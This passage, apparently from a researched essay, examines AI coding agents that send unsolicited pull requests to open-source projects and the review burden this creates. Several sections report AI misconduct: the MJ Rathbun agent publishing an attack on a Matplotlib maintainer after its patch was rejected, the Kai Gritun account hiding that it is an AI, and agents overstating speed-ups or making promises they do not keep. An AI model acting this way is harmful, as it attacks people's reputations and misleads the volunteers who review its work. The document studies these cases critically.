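Matplotlib's maintainers eventually decided against the change because the speed-up was fragile and varied from one machine to another. They would not have merged the pull request whoever had sent it, so b in the submission rule was roughly zero. A human beginner would have been just as disappointed, as one of Shambaugh's readers objected, but would have learned something from the discussion, and the maintainers might have gained a future colleague.

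Closing the pull request probably took Shambaugh little effort, since he did it without a technical review. Nearly all the burden came afterwards. He recalls spending hours that day writing his own account because he wanted it online before people accepted the agent's version. About a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. Ars Technica, a technology news site, then covered the story using quotes that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him, and withdrew the article after he complained. An operator who estimated r from the time needed to read a three-file patch would have missed all of this.

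### How much the operator did

It matters here whether the agent wrote the attack on its own or the operator asked for it, but the public record is less conclusive than the headlines suggest.

| Point in question | What the public record shows | What rests on the operator's word |
|---|---|---|
| Whether software ran the account | Activity at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours | It was an OpenClaw agent using several companies' models |
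| Who chose the task | The account responded to a public good first issue | The agent found projects through its own scheduled tasks |
| Who decided to attack Shambaugh | The account published the article eight hours into that stretch | The operator did not ask for it or read it beforehand |
| Who wrote the personality file | The agent and the operator published nearly identical copies | The operator does not know when some of the lines appeared |
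| How the operator reacted | The account stayed active, and its comments mention later guidance | The guidance was to be more professional |

GitHub data that Shambaugh collected with help from a reader, Robert Lehmann, shows the account active without a long break from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. Nobody works that long by hand, so this is good evidence that software was doing the work. It is weaker evidence about who gave the instructions, because an operator needs only a minute to type "write something about this guy". GitHub records the account's activity on the site but not the messages between the operator and the agent.

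In a comment on *Malicious AI* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier's blog post about the case, Daniel Feenberg argued that nobody can know the agent was autonomous without seeing the prompt, and that the human is responsible in any case. The operator has since published the personality file, but that is only part of what the agent was told, and it could be incomplete or edited.

The operator's denial isn't perfectly clear either. As Shambaugh quotes it, the operator says they did not instruct the agent to attack him, then writes "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", then says they did not review the article. The middle part is almost certainly missing a "not", since it makes no sense otherwise. The Decoder also understood the statement as a denial. Still, it was hastily typed by an anonymous person who has every reason to play down their part.

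The agent's own comments are no more reliable. In one, it wrote that its instructions to "work out issues with maintainers" and stop wasting money on arguments had arrived only after the incident, which fits the operator's account. But in the same comment, the agent named "MJ (crabby-rathbun)", which is the agent itself, as its deployer, and Shambaugh advised against reading much into the comment.

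Shambaugh put the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75%. He pointed to how quickly it produced two long articles with factual errors, the contrast between their style and the operator's misspelled prose, and the lack of further attacks. He gave 20% to the possibility that the operator ordered or approved the attack, perhaps for attention or amusement, and the remaining 5% to the possibility that a person was pretending to be an agent. As evidence that this last possibility was plausible, he cited an early study from Tsinghua University estimating that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

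These odds are the judgement of one person, who was also the target, but he set out the evidence for and against his preferred explanation. One of his readers, commenting as Évelyne, doubted that the agent had acted alone because the attack seemed too different in tone from its other posts. The reader suggested that the operator had been acting out a character through the agent and took the rejection personally.

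Even if the agent had no direction that day, the operator may have written a combative personality file and left the agent to act on it. The misspelled first line and a misspelled reference to the First Amendment look like a human's work. But OpenClaw's standard file contains a line inviting the agent to edit it, and some of the other lines read like AI writing. The operator blamed the changes on time the agent had spent on Moltbook. On either account, the operator ran an agent with public accounts and did not keep track of what its instructions said.

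Shambaugh thinks exactly how autonomous the agent was makes little difference to people in his position, because personal attacks that are easy to produce are a problem whether an agent starts them or a person orders them. He is probably right as far as maintainers deciding how to protect themselves are concerned, but the question matters more for operators. If the agent acted alone, then "Open PRs", a boastful personality file and an operator who didn't want to answer questions were enough to produce the attack, and other operators could produce one without meaning to.

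Human contributors have long written angry posts about rejected patches, and language models learn from text that includes such posts. The agent did not need anything like hurt feelings to write one too.

### What the case says about reputation metrics

There is little evidence that the agent in the Matplotlib case was chasing credit, although people have described it that way. The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator also stayed anonymous, so the merged pull requests could not have improved their CV. The quoted instructions do not mention stars, followers or a number of merges.

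There are hints of other aims. In *About MJ Rathbun*, its self-introduction, Rathbun mentions earning cryptocurrency to pay for more computing power, alongside contributing to science. But an agent's website is not good evidence of what its operator wanted, and this line could have come from the operator, the agent or something it read on Moltbook. Someone created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency an hour or two after the story took off, but Shambaugh thought this was more likely the work of opportunists than of the operator.

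The case shows that unwanted work can reach a project and burden a maintainer even when nobody is seeking a reputation. The operator's curiosity and a target of opened pull requests were enough. Removing public counts would not have prevented it, because the operator wasn't using them. The operator did use a kind of private count, though. The question "what code did you fix?" is about output, so an agent that had spent the day reading a project's rules and decided to leave the project alone would have had little to report.

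In the dispute itself, the agent also compared a 36% speed-up with a 25% one and treated the larger number as proof that Matplotlib should have accepted its patch. Shambaugh was trying to teach a newcomer, a goal with no comparable measure.

### Kai Gritun and merges as a credential

Another account active that month, under the name "Kai Gritun", provides better evidence about reputation. Gooding described it for the security company Socket in *AI Agent Lands PRs in Major OSS Projects*. Within two weeks of its creation, the account had opened 103 pull requests across 95 projects. Maintainers had merged several, including some in Nx, a tool for building large software projects, and ESLint Plugin Unicorn, a set of rules for checking JavaScript code.

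Socket learned of Kai Gritun because it emailed one of the company's developers, Nolan Lawson, who maintains the JavaScript database PouchDB. According to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026), it introduced itself as "an autonomous AI agent". It mentioned "6+ merged PRs on OpenClaw" and said that it wanted to contribute to high-impact projects. Kai Gritun also advertised paid help with setting up and running OpenClaw. Apostol's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* noted, however, that the GitHub account did not disclose that it was an AI.

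In the email, somebody or something presents merged pull requests to a stranger as proof of competence, something missing from the Matplotlib case. Socket called the whole pattern "reputation farming", meaning that the account was generating activity to look trustworthy. This is a reasonable inference from the merges, emails and services for sale, but it remains an inference because nobody has published the operator's instructions. Socket also has a commercial interest in the warning, because it sells protection against malicious open-source code.

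The claim of autonomy also deserves some suspicion. It comes from the email, and a business that sells help with autonomous agents has an obvious reason to present itself as one. A person could have chosen the projects, read the changes and used the agent's name as advertising. About seven pull requests a day makes heavy use of AI likely, but it doesn't show who chose them.

In the submission rule, v is larger for a merge that helps win paying customers than for one that only adds to a profile. If one merge brought in $200 of business, an operator spending $0.50 per attempt would break even with one acceptance in 400 attempts. The account averaged barely more than one pull request per project, so each maintainer typically saw a single contribution from a newcomer, which projects have learned to welcome, and had to look at the account's other activity to see the rest.

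Socket found nothing malicious in the merged work and acknowledged that open source had technically gained some improvements. It worried that an account with a record of useful contributions might later find it easier to carry out a supply-chain attack, in which someone puts harmful code into a component that many other programs use. OpenSSF, a foundation that works on open-source security, had warned about reputation farming long before this, in June 2024. *OpenSSF Warns of Reputation Farming Leveraging Closed GitHub Issues and PRs* (Gooding, 2024) reported that the foundation had seen users inflate their status through activity on issues and pull requests that were already closed. An agent can now build a reputation by contributing new work instead, some of it good enough to merge.

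The two cases also suggest that operators have an incentive to hide that their agents are AIs. MJ Rathbun was recognisable as an agent, so Matplotlib turned it away without examining the code. Kai Gritun did not say on GitHub that it was an AI, and several projects reviewed and merged its changes. Two accounts are too few to show a trend, and other differences between the projects and the patches may explain the results. But where a project refuses all agents, an honest label reduces p to zero, so an operator who cares only about merges does better without one.

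### Open-ended goals outside code

The same thing can happen without pull requests. AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, gives a group of AI agents their own computers and email accounts and sets them a shared goal. At Christmas 2025 the goal was to perform random acts of kindness. The agents sent unsolicited thank-you emails to well-known programmers, including Rob Pike, one of the creators of the Go programming language, who responded furiously in public.

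Nobody stood to gain a credential from those emails, but as with "open PRs", an agent could carry out the instruction by sending something, whether or not the recipient wanted to hear from it. The time and annoyance fell on the recipient. A thank-you email takes much less time to deal with than a patch, but Pike objected mainly to receiving gratitude from a machine, and the goal gave the agents no reason to check first whether he wanted it.

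In early 2026, Wikipedia's volunteer editors blocked an agent that had been writing and editing articles without the approval Wikipedia requires for automated accounts. The agent then published blog posts objecting to the block. The case resembles MJ Rathbun's, but the editors were in a stronger position than most software maintainers. Wikipedia had required bot operators to apply for permission since long before language models could write an article. An operator has to explain what a bot will do, and persuade somebody that it is worth having, before volunteers start checking its work.

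## How many unwanted contributions projects receive

MJ Rathbun and Kai Gritun became known because people they had contacted wrote about them. To learn how common submissions like theirs are, researchers also have to find the ones nobody wrote about. One team counted the pull requests that maintainers had called slop, which misses many unwanted ones. Another compared all the contributions that projects received with a forecast, which misses fewer but makes it hard to say what caused the difference.

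### Pull requests that maintainers called slop

Some maintainers mark pull requests they consider slop by renaming them or adding a label such as "slop" or "ai-spam". For *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Hugo Raskin, Xavier Devroey and Benoît Vanderose searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub projects for pull requests marked this way and found 1,959, opened up to the end of July 2026. Raskin checked them by hand and removed 173 false matches, including some from projects where "slop" meant something else, which left 1,786.

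The oldest dates from July 2024. For more than a year after that, there were never more than five in a month. The number then rose to 13 in September 2025 and 50 in October, fell back for the rest of the year, and climbed from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May. There were 327 in June and 335 in July, so the rise had paused by the end of the data.

Projects closed 97.9% of the flagged pull requests without merging them, half of them within about six hours, and merged only 11. In 2014, before AI coding tools existed, Gousios, Pinzger and van Deursen found that projects merged about 85% of pull requests. This difference doesn't show how AI-written code fares in general, because a maintainer who has just called a pull request slop is unlikely to merge it.

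Most of the flagged changes were small. The median change altered 37 lines in two files, the same number of files as the median in the 2014 study. A few enormous ones pulled the average up to nearly 1,800 lines. Two thirds of the pull requests referred to an existing issue, as one would expect from either an agent told to look for open issues or a keen beginner.

Contributors disclosed their AI use at the outset in 13.9% of cases and admitted it after a maintainer asked in another 1.6%. In the rest, maintainers usually judged by how the contribution looked. Contributors protested in 4.1% of cases, and some of them denied having used AI. Mistakes may be more common than protests, since a beginner whose first patch has just been labelled slop may leave without objecting.

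Maintainers gave various reasons, sometimes several for one pull request:

| Reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| None given | 439 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 |
| Made no sense to the maintainer | 122 |
| Looked AI-generated | 117 |
| Had no value for the project | 92 |
| Broke other contribution rules | 88 |
| Duplicated another open pull request | 76 |
| Lacked evidence of testing | 67 |
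| Did not fix the underlying problem | 64 |

Raskin and colleagues conclude that most of the pull requests got no explanation, but 439 is only about a quarter of the total. Several of the most common reasons are unrelated to whether the code worked. A correct fix can violate an AI policy, and people also write poor fixes without AI. The count therefore measures how often maintainers were confident enough to record that something was unwanted AI output.

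### Many senders and a few projects

The flagged pull requests came from only 76 of the 10,000 projects. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running AI models, received 454, and Click, a Python library for building command-line programs, received 291. Together they accounted for about 42% of the total. The median affected project received between four and five in two years, which is a minor nuisance.

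These two projects may attract more slop than others, or they may just label it more consistently. Their rules also make labelling more likely. Maintainers at Click have closed pull requests because the project doesn't allow generative AI at all, and those at Transformers have turned away first-time contributors for using it. A competent AI-written patch could therefore be labelled slop in these projects but not in others.

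The 1,786 flagged pull requests came from 1,074 accounts. The median account had one, and the most active had 52. Click's 291 came from 256 accounts. This looks more like many people each trying once or twice than a few always-on agents bombarding the projects. Still, 712 of the pull requests, or 40%, were at least their author's second. Even if every project had blocked each account after its first flagged submission, the other 60% would still have arrived.

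This doesn't rule out mass submission. An account's total includes only the pull requests that someone flagged in these 10,000 projects. An account like Kai Gritun's, which spread its pull requests over nearly 100 projects, could appear in the data once or not at all. One operator can also run several accounts. Checking the 1,074 accounts' other submissions would help settle the question, but the study didn't do this.

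Raskin and colleagues call their count a lower bound. Their search misses any bad pull request that a maintainer closed without using one of the search terms, and they have no way to estimate how often this happened. Some pull requests also disappear, as seven did between the search and the detailed reading. The 9,924 projects with no flagged pull requests may therefore include many that received slop.

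The trend is less certain than the minimum because the phrase "AI slop" became popular during the same period. A project that started using the label in May 2026 will seem to have had no problem before then. Fourteen projects had their first flagged pull request that month, more than in any other month. Some of the rise could come from maintainers starting to label a kind of pull request they had already been closing.

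### Comparing 2025 with a forecast

Afroz and colleagues, who collected the maintainers' complaints described above, also gathered about 1.2 million pull requests and 820,000 issues from 294 projects, covering January 2023 to December 2025. Every project had at least 5,000 stars and came from an online directory of projects with good first issues, so the sample favours projects that invite strangers to contribute. Together, the projects received an average of about 34,000 pull requests a month. A few hundred flagged pull requests a month across 10,000 projects is very few by comparison, even if the true number is several times higher.

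Afroz and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the weekly figures for 2023 and 2024 and used it to forecast every week of 2025. They treated the difference between the forecast and the actual figures as the effect of AI.

| Weekly measure | 2025 compared with forecast |
|---|---|
| Pull requests opened | 6.80% higher |
| Share of pull requests merged | 1.06% lower |
| Pull requests from one-time contributors | 5.84% higher |
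| Share of those merged | 18.18% lower |
| Issues opened | 8.12% lower |
| Share of issues completed | 3.40% lower |

A one-time contributor is someone who has submitted exactly one pull request or issue to a project. The 18.18% fall in the merge rate is relative to the forecast. In absolute terms, the rate was about nine percentage points below the forecast, which implies that projects merged roughly 40% of these pull requests, compared with a forecast of roughly 50%.

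One-time contributors sent only about 25 of the roughly 520 additional pull requests a week, or one per project every twelve weeks. Projects also merged a smaller share of one-time contributors' pull requests, so the number left unmerged rose by more, perhaps 50 a week, or one per project every six weeks. The paper's title compares AI slop to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a server with so many requests that it stops working. These average increases are far too small to resemble such an attack, though an average over 294 projects can hide a few that received many more unwanted pull requests.

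One busy project can also move the total. Kibana, a data-visualisation product from the company Elastic, received 364 pull requests a week in 2024 and 545 in 2025. That increase equals about a third of the excess for all 294 projects. Elastic's own employees presumably write much of Kibana's code, in which case the increase is weak evidence about outside contributors who use coding agents.

### Whether AI caused the difference

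The café owner's estimate would be wrong if a rival across the street had closed in the same month. Researchers usually guard against this with a comparison group, such as cafés far from the tram line. Afroz and colleagues had none, because AI tools had reached all of open source. Their estimate of AI's effect therefore includes the effects of anything else that changed in 2025, including growth in the number of GitHub users. Kibana's pull requests had already grown by 20% the year before.

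The study also didn't observe anyone using AI. It treats the start of 2025 as the turning point because that was the year complaints converged and AI assistance became routine. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025 and OpenAI released its Codex agent in May, but maintainers in Raskin's sample flagged almost no pull requests until September. Most of the year that Afroz and colleagues analysed therefore came before the rise in flagged pull requests, and their data end before the rise became steep. Chatbots could have had an effect earlier, but the two studies mostly measure different periods, so they do less to confirm each other than it might seem.

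To check the model, the researchers tested it as if the change had happened in January 2024, a year early. A sound method should find no effect at that date. It found none on the number of pull requests or the share merged, but it did find significant effects on issues. Something was already changing there, so the issue results can't be attributed to AI. Issue volume in 2025 also moved in the opposite direction from what the researchers had predicted. They suggest that tools for finding bugs arrived later than tools for writing patches, and point to a rebound in issues late in the year. This explanation fits the data, but they came up with it after seeing the results.

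The check covered only the totals for all contributors, so it didn't test the largest result, which was the fall in the merge rate for one-time contributors.

The researchers removed accounts whose names marked them as bots, to focus on human participation. Devin, for example, submits its work as "devin-ai-integration[bot]", so it was excluded. An agent that uses its operator's account remains in the data, as would an account with a name like crabby-rathbun. The study therefore leaves out some of the most openly automated work and probably understates how much agents contributed.

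The fall in one-time contributors' merge rate is still hard to dismiss. It was large compared with the usual weekly variation, and it fits the decline that Hoshikawa and colleagues found for newcomers, though that decline began before coding agents were common. Pull-request counts can't show whether submissions got worse or maintainers became quicker to close strangers' work, and both may well have happened.

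### Studies in which agents do well

Other researchers have found that projects accept most of the pull requests agents write. In an early study, *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 567 pull requests made with Claude Code in the tool's first two months. Projects merged 83.8% of them, compared with 91.0% of similar pull requests written without it. The median time to merge was a little over an hour for both groups.

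The comparison is careful, but its matching method leaves out strangers. For every agent-made pull request, the researchers looked for one that the same person had written for the same project without the agent. They dropped 176 agent-made pull requests because they couldn't find enough matches. Someone who used an agent to send a single patch and then left could not be in the sample, so the study shows how projects treat a familiar contributor who starts using an agent.

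Contributors often decide whether to merge their own pull requests. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, examined 2,019 pull requests from developers who use Claude Code. The developers had merged 95% of them themselves, and 90% had no approval from any other account. Hua found no significant effect of better models on the amount of merged work. But when people approve their own changes, a merge shows only that they were satisfied, not whether a maintainer elsewhere would have wanted the change.

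Much of the other research draws on AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that carry traces of a coding agent. An early release had 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 projects, according to *VeeReview* (2026). The version that runs to March 2026 has 7,685,281 pull requests from six agents. AIDev records which agent made a pull request and what happened to it, but not what the operator asked for or whether the operator read the result.

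Very few pull requests from coding agents go to well-known projects. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a version of the AIDev dataset with 2.7 million pull requests, of which 71,677, or less than 3%, were in projects with more than 100 stars. Many of the others were probably in people's own small projects, where no volunteer had to review them.

Researchers who want to exclude trivial projects usually set a minimum number of stars. This still leaves pull requests from both project members and strangers, but other selection criteria can remove the strangers. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) began with 28,769 pull requests from projects with at least 100 stars. It excluded developers who had no pull requests from before 2025, then those who had used agents in more than one project, which left only 9,427 pull requests. These exclusions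 suited its comparison of how experienced and less experienced developers use agents, but the first removes newcomers and the second removes anyone who behaves like Kai Gritun.

The overall merge rate also depends on which agents are in the sample. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) studied Python projects with more than 100 stars. Those projects merged 90% of the pull requests from OpenAI Codex, which supplied nearly two thirds of the sample, but only about 55% of those from the other four agents combined. Adjusted for differences between projects, the estimated merge rates were 73.5% for Codex, 84.3% for Claude Code and 43.0% for Devin. People's pull requests had a merge rate of about 85%.

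The table orders these samples by the share merged. One sample, from *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026), consists of agents' pull requests that at least one person had commented on.

| Study | Whose pull requests | Share merged |
|---|---|---|
| Raskin and colleagues | Anyone's, if a maintainer flagged them as slop | 0.6% |
| Afroz and colleagues | One-time contributors', with or without AI | About 40% |
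| Qi and colleagues | Agents' performance fixes, in projects with over 100 stars | 57% |
| Peralta and colleagues | Agents', in projects with at least 500 stars | 63% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Agents', for developers active before 2025 | 72% |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | Agents', in Python projects with over 100 stars | 77% |
| Watanabe and colleagues | Claude Code's, for people who also submitted their own work | 84% |
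| Hua | Claude Code users', mostly in their own projects | 95% within a week |

The studies also cover different years, agents and kinds of task, so membership alone can't explain the order. But membership also makes a large difference in studies that don't focus on AI. In the projects around Galaxy, a platform for analysing scientific data, maintainers merged 51% of pull requests from external authors and 87% of the rest, according to *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026). *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026) also found that pull requests from members and owners had much higher odds of being merged in nf-core, a collection of programs for scientific data analysis.

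Qi and colleagues found a similar pattern for agents. Projects merged between 31% and 37% of an agent's performance fixes when it had little record of accepted work there, and 70% when it had a strong one. The type of problem a fix addressed, and the tests and measurements that came with it, made no detectable difference to whether it was merged. Maintainers may trust an agent more once they are familiar with it, or the projects where it has a strong record may be the ones whose own developers run it every day.

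None of these studies separately measures the share of unsolicited agent-written pull requests from strangers that projects accept, which is the figure that would matter most here. It is hard to calculate because GitHub's public information doesn't reliably show who is an outsider. Hua used that information to pick out authors who seemed to have no connection with a project, and found that they had merged 94% of their accepted pull requests themselves. Outsiders can't merge their own pull requests, so most of these authors must have had access that GitHub didn't show.

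### Why projects refuse agents' work

A refusal doesn't always mean the agent failed. Peralta and colleagues read 353 refused pull requests and found that 35.7% had a clear technical failure, such as a failed test or a reviewer saying the change didn't work. Another 31.2% were duplicates, experiments, abandoned work and similar cases. They couldn't find a reason for the remaining 33.1%.

Projects also gave no explanation for 64.1% of the refusals that Watanabe and colleagues examined and 61% of those in Qi's sample. Any ranking of reasons therefore covers only the refusals that someone explained, and it may leave out the weakest submissions.

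Among explained refusals, duplication comes up repeatedly. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises an analysis by Ehsani and colleagues in which most refusals came from reviewers abandoning the pull request, duplicates, and failing builds or tests. One would expect duplicates when many agents search the same lists of open issues. Even a good fix can waste a maintainer's time if someone else has already submitted one.

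Another recurring complaint is that pull requests are too large. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) compared rejected pull requests from agents and people, and found that all those rejected for being too large came from agents. People can also write oversized patches, but it takes them much longer.

Maintainers have to deal with duplicate pull requests, although an agent's developer can fairly exclude them from the agent's failure rate. Refusal rates therefore overstate how often agents write bad code, but they don't overstate how many pull requests maintainers handled and didn't use.

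### What happens after a merge

Some accepted contributions later need fixing. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) searched popular projects for pull requests that repaired a recently merged one. Within 30 days, 4.5% of agents' merged pull requests had needed such a fix. In projects that had merged work from both agents and people, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' work as for people's, with a margin of error from 1.10 to 2.39. The search covered only fixes that changed the same files, so the true rates are probably higher for both.

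The same agent wrote 69.6% of the repairs. Maintainers didn't have to write these, but each one is another pull request that someone has to review, unless the project merges agents' work unread.

Other problems may go unnoticed because nobody looks for them. Qi and colleagues reran 30 merged performance fixes and found that 18 delivered an adequate improvement. Three improved speed by less than the agent had claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 changed what the program did with inputs that the tests didn't cover. The researchers also tried to rerun 30 rejected fixes. They got 23 to work, and six of those delivered the claimed improvement. These were small trials, and agents had built most of the test workloads for the rejected fixes, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

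## What reviewing costs maintainers

Counts of pull requests don't measure how long maintainers take to deal with them. The submission rule assumed that every review takes the same effort, r. In practice, a maintainer has to decide whether to look at a pull request, then understand, check and discuss it, and finally either explain a refusal or accept code that somebody will have to maintain for years.

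### The backlog at Apache DataFusion

Andrew Lamb helps maintain Apache DataFusion, a query engine that other programs use to search and analyse data. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) reports that the project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. Between June and October, the number of accounts opening their first DataFusion pull request each month more than tripled. One account opened 12 in under three hours. Several accounts sent pull requests to more than 20 projects within 30 days.

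The growing total of open pull requests means work was arriving faster than the maintainers could finish it, but these counts of GitHub activity don't show how much of that work was bad. Lamb thinks most of the new pull requests came from short prompts to coding agents, with little or no human review, but he is inferring this from the pace and the replies. He also thinks most of the senders meant well, and points out that asking an agent to "find and fix bugs in open source projects" is not obviously malicious. MJ Rathbun's operator asked for nearly the same thing.

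Lamb used to review other people's work as he would want them to review his. If someone had made the effort to learn DataFusion, the Rust programming language and the project's procedures, he felt the maintainers owed them a review. He believes this helped the project build a strong community. By the autumn he could no longer review this way, which he found "deeply demotivating".

Automated tests were delayed too. They used to start within a minute or two because the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit that hosts DataFusion, had ample capacity on GitHub's testing service. On some days in the autumn, they took more than seven hours to start. The wait fell to minutes after the project changed where it runs its tests, but the number of open pull requests was still climbing on 1 December.

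### Deciding what to read

The quickest way to deal with a pull request is to close it unread, but somebody first has to decide that this is safe. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about how they make such decisions. The researchers emailed code reviewers from projects known to receive agents' work and developers from other established open-source projects, and advertised on LinkedIn. About 78% of the respondents had reviewed at least ten pull requests they took to be mostly AI-written, and nearly half had reviewed more than 40. Some described reviewing at work, so the answers don't come only from volunteers. People with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply.

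Among respondents, 78% said they had more pull requests to review after AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant. Low-effort AI-generated submissions from newcomers were at least a minor issue for 61% and a major problem for 26%. The researchers did not check these self-reported answers against the projects' records.

Respondents did not usually refuse AI-written work outright. Two thirds wanted the automated tests to pass before they started reading, and 57% wanted a clear description. About 65% were more likely to postpone or skip a pull request with a vague, generic description, and about half said the same of one that was very large or that changed the program's behaviour without adding tests. Only 19% applied the same entry criteria to every author, human or AI. These filters save time later, but a maintainer still has to read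 a description to judge whether it is vague.

Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work left to a reviewer when a pull request looks complete but something important is unresolved: what it is for, how far it should reach, how the author checked it, or who will maintain it. The name comes from technical debt, the future work that programmers create when they take a shortcut. With reviewability debt, the contributor takes the shortcut and the reviewer has to do the extra work almost at once. The researchers present this as an interpretation of people's answers and say they did not measure reviewers' time. The idea is still useful because it explains how a reviewer can have to do a lot of work on a correct patch just to find out that it is correct.

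### Understanding code that nobody has read

*An Endless Stream of AI Slop* identifies the burden on reviewers as one of the main themes in online discussions of "AI slop". One reviewer described feeling like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". In September 2025, the researchers searched for the phrase "AI slop" on Hacker News and three programming forums on Reddit, and kept 15 documents containing 1,154 posts. They used Claude Code to sort the posts into 15 categories, then checked every label by hand and changed 234.

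A reviewer can often find out why a change was written a certain way by asking the person who wrote it. When an agent wrote the change and nobody has read it, the reviewer has to work out its purpose from the code and from a description that the same agent probably wrote. One team wrote in a post that it had 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers. If each review took half an hour, which is only a guess, each reviewer would spend an average of two and a half hours a day on them.

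Searching for "AI slop" finds people with complaints, so the posts show what kinds of burden developers describe, but not how common those burdens are. Many of the posts are also about colleagues at a company. A volunteer can ignore a stranger's patch more easily than an employee can ignore a teammate's, but is less likely to be paid for reading it.

Agents can add to maintainers' work by writing too much. In one DataFusion pull request, Lamb repeatedly asked the contributor to read the code comments and put them in their own words, and the change shrank from 1,526 added lines to 1,164. Another pull request began with more than 1,200 lines of changes, and the project merged a version with 191. Both changes improved, but only after a maintainer had read the long version and gone through several rounds of revision.

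### Why passing the tests is not enough

Reviewing would be much easier if maintainers could merge every patch that passed the automated tests. An experiment published in March 2026 examined how often that would be a mistake. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real issues in open-source Python projects, where an AI system succeeds if its patch passes a set of tests. Four active maintainers from three of these projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches and decided whether they would merge them, without being told which patches came from an AI.

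The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Because reviewers can disagree about a good change, the researchers counted 68% as a full score, so an AI model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the original problem.

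The exact share is probably out of date, since the newest model in the experiment was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually respond to comments and try again. But a maintainer who knows that half of the patches are good still has to read all of them to find out which ones, and the same would be true if 90% were good.

Failing the tests was more informative than passing them. The researchers had maintainers review a small number of failed patches, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue for which the tests had rejected a valid fix. Tests are therefore an easy way to screen out bad patches, but a poor way to decide what to merge.

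Tests are even less reassuring when an agent has written them along with the code. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* points out that generated tests can contain the same mistaken assumptions as the code. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* describes a case in which an agent made up external services and then wrote imitations of them to test against, so the code worked only with those imitations. A sensible check is to run a new test on the old code, where it should fail. This would have caught the sbt pull request that claimed to fix a bug that no longer existed.

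Rahman and colleagues asked respondents how willing they would be to accept various changes without further explanation if all the tests passed. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

| Type of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86% | 74% |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 79% | 62% |
| Reorganising code without changing what it does | 52% | 20% |
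| Performance improvement | 23% | 12% |
| Complex new feature | 12% | 8% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

Few respondents would accept a risky change based on its tests alone, even from a person. The gap between people and AI is largest for reorganised code, where the contributor promises that the code behaves as before and the tests may not cover the places where it doesn't. The gaps may be somewhat exaggerated because the questionnaire always asked about people's work first and emphasised the need for explanation more when asking about AI.

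*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a second paper based on the same survey, describes how reviewers say they respond to AI-written changes. Sixty-one percent required more evidence for them than for human-written changes. If they still had doubts after review, 44% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a person's. Fifty-five percent would want to reason through the critical cases themselves for AI-written code, compared with 29% for human-written code. Respondents also said more often that they would run AI-written code on their own computers or rewrite part of it to check difficult logic, which are among the slowest ways to review a change.

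Reviewers' actions may differ from what they say in surveys. The same paper describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept small code revisions labelled as the work of a person or an AI. The label had no clear effect on their decisions. The survey and the experiment can both be right, because judging a few lines in an experiment is much easier than taking responsibility for a whole pull request. But the survey's percentages don't measure extra work.

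### Discussing a patch with an agent

The evidence about discussion is better because GitHub records it. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects, dating from 2022 to November 2025, each attached to a particular block of changed code. Conversations averaged 1.76 comments when people reviewed human-written code and 11.8% more when they reviewed an agent's code, which is about one additional comment for every five conversations.

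This figure measures comments, which can take ten seconds or an hour to write, so it doesn't show how much time reviewers spent. It is based on the 6,519 conversations in which a person reviewed an agent's code, a little over 2% of the total. Zhong and colleagues identified agents by their accounts, so an agent's patch counted as human-written if someone submitted it under their own name. They also chose projects that used AI reviewers heavily, so much of the agents' work was probably invited, and the figure may be a poor guide to unsolicited patches from strangers.

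In 48% of conversations about human-written code, the reviewer's opening comments led directly to a change that the project kept. The figure for agent-written code was 18%, although many of the other conversations continued with the agent's replies and may have produced a change later. In one 16-turn exchange, a reviewer asked an agent to move some of its changes into a separate pull request. The agent said it would, but when the reviewer asked where the new pull request was, it replied that it could not create one.

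Lamb's problem was with people who passed his comments to an agent and posted its answers, which are harder for a reviewer to identify than replies from an agent's own account. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, from October 2026, he describes getting what appear to be unedited AI replies within minutes. He learns little from them and doubits that the contributors learn much either. He could give an agent the same instructions himself. Prompt replies, normally welcome from a contributor, can make things worse because a reply that takes the contributor a minute puts the pull request straight back in the maintainer's queue.

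### Refusing a change, or keeping it

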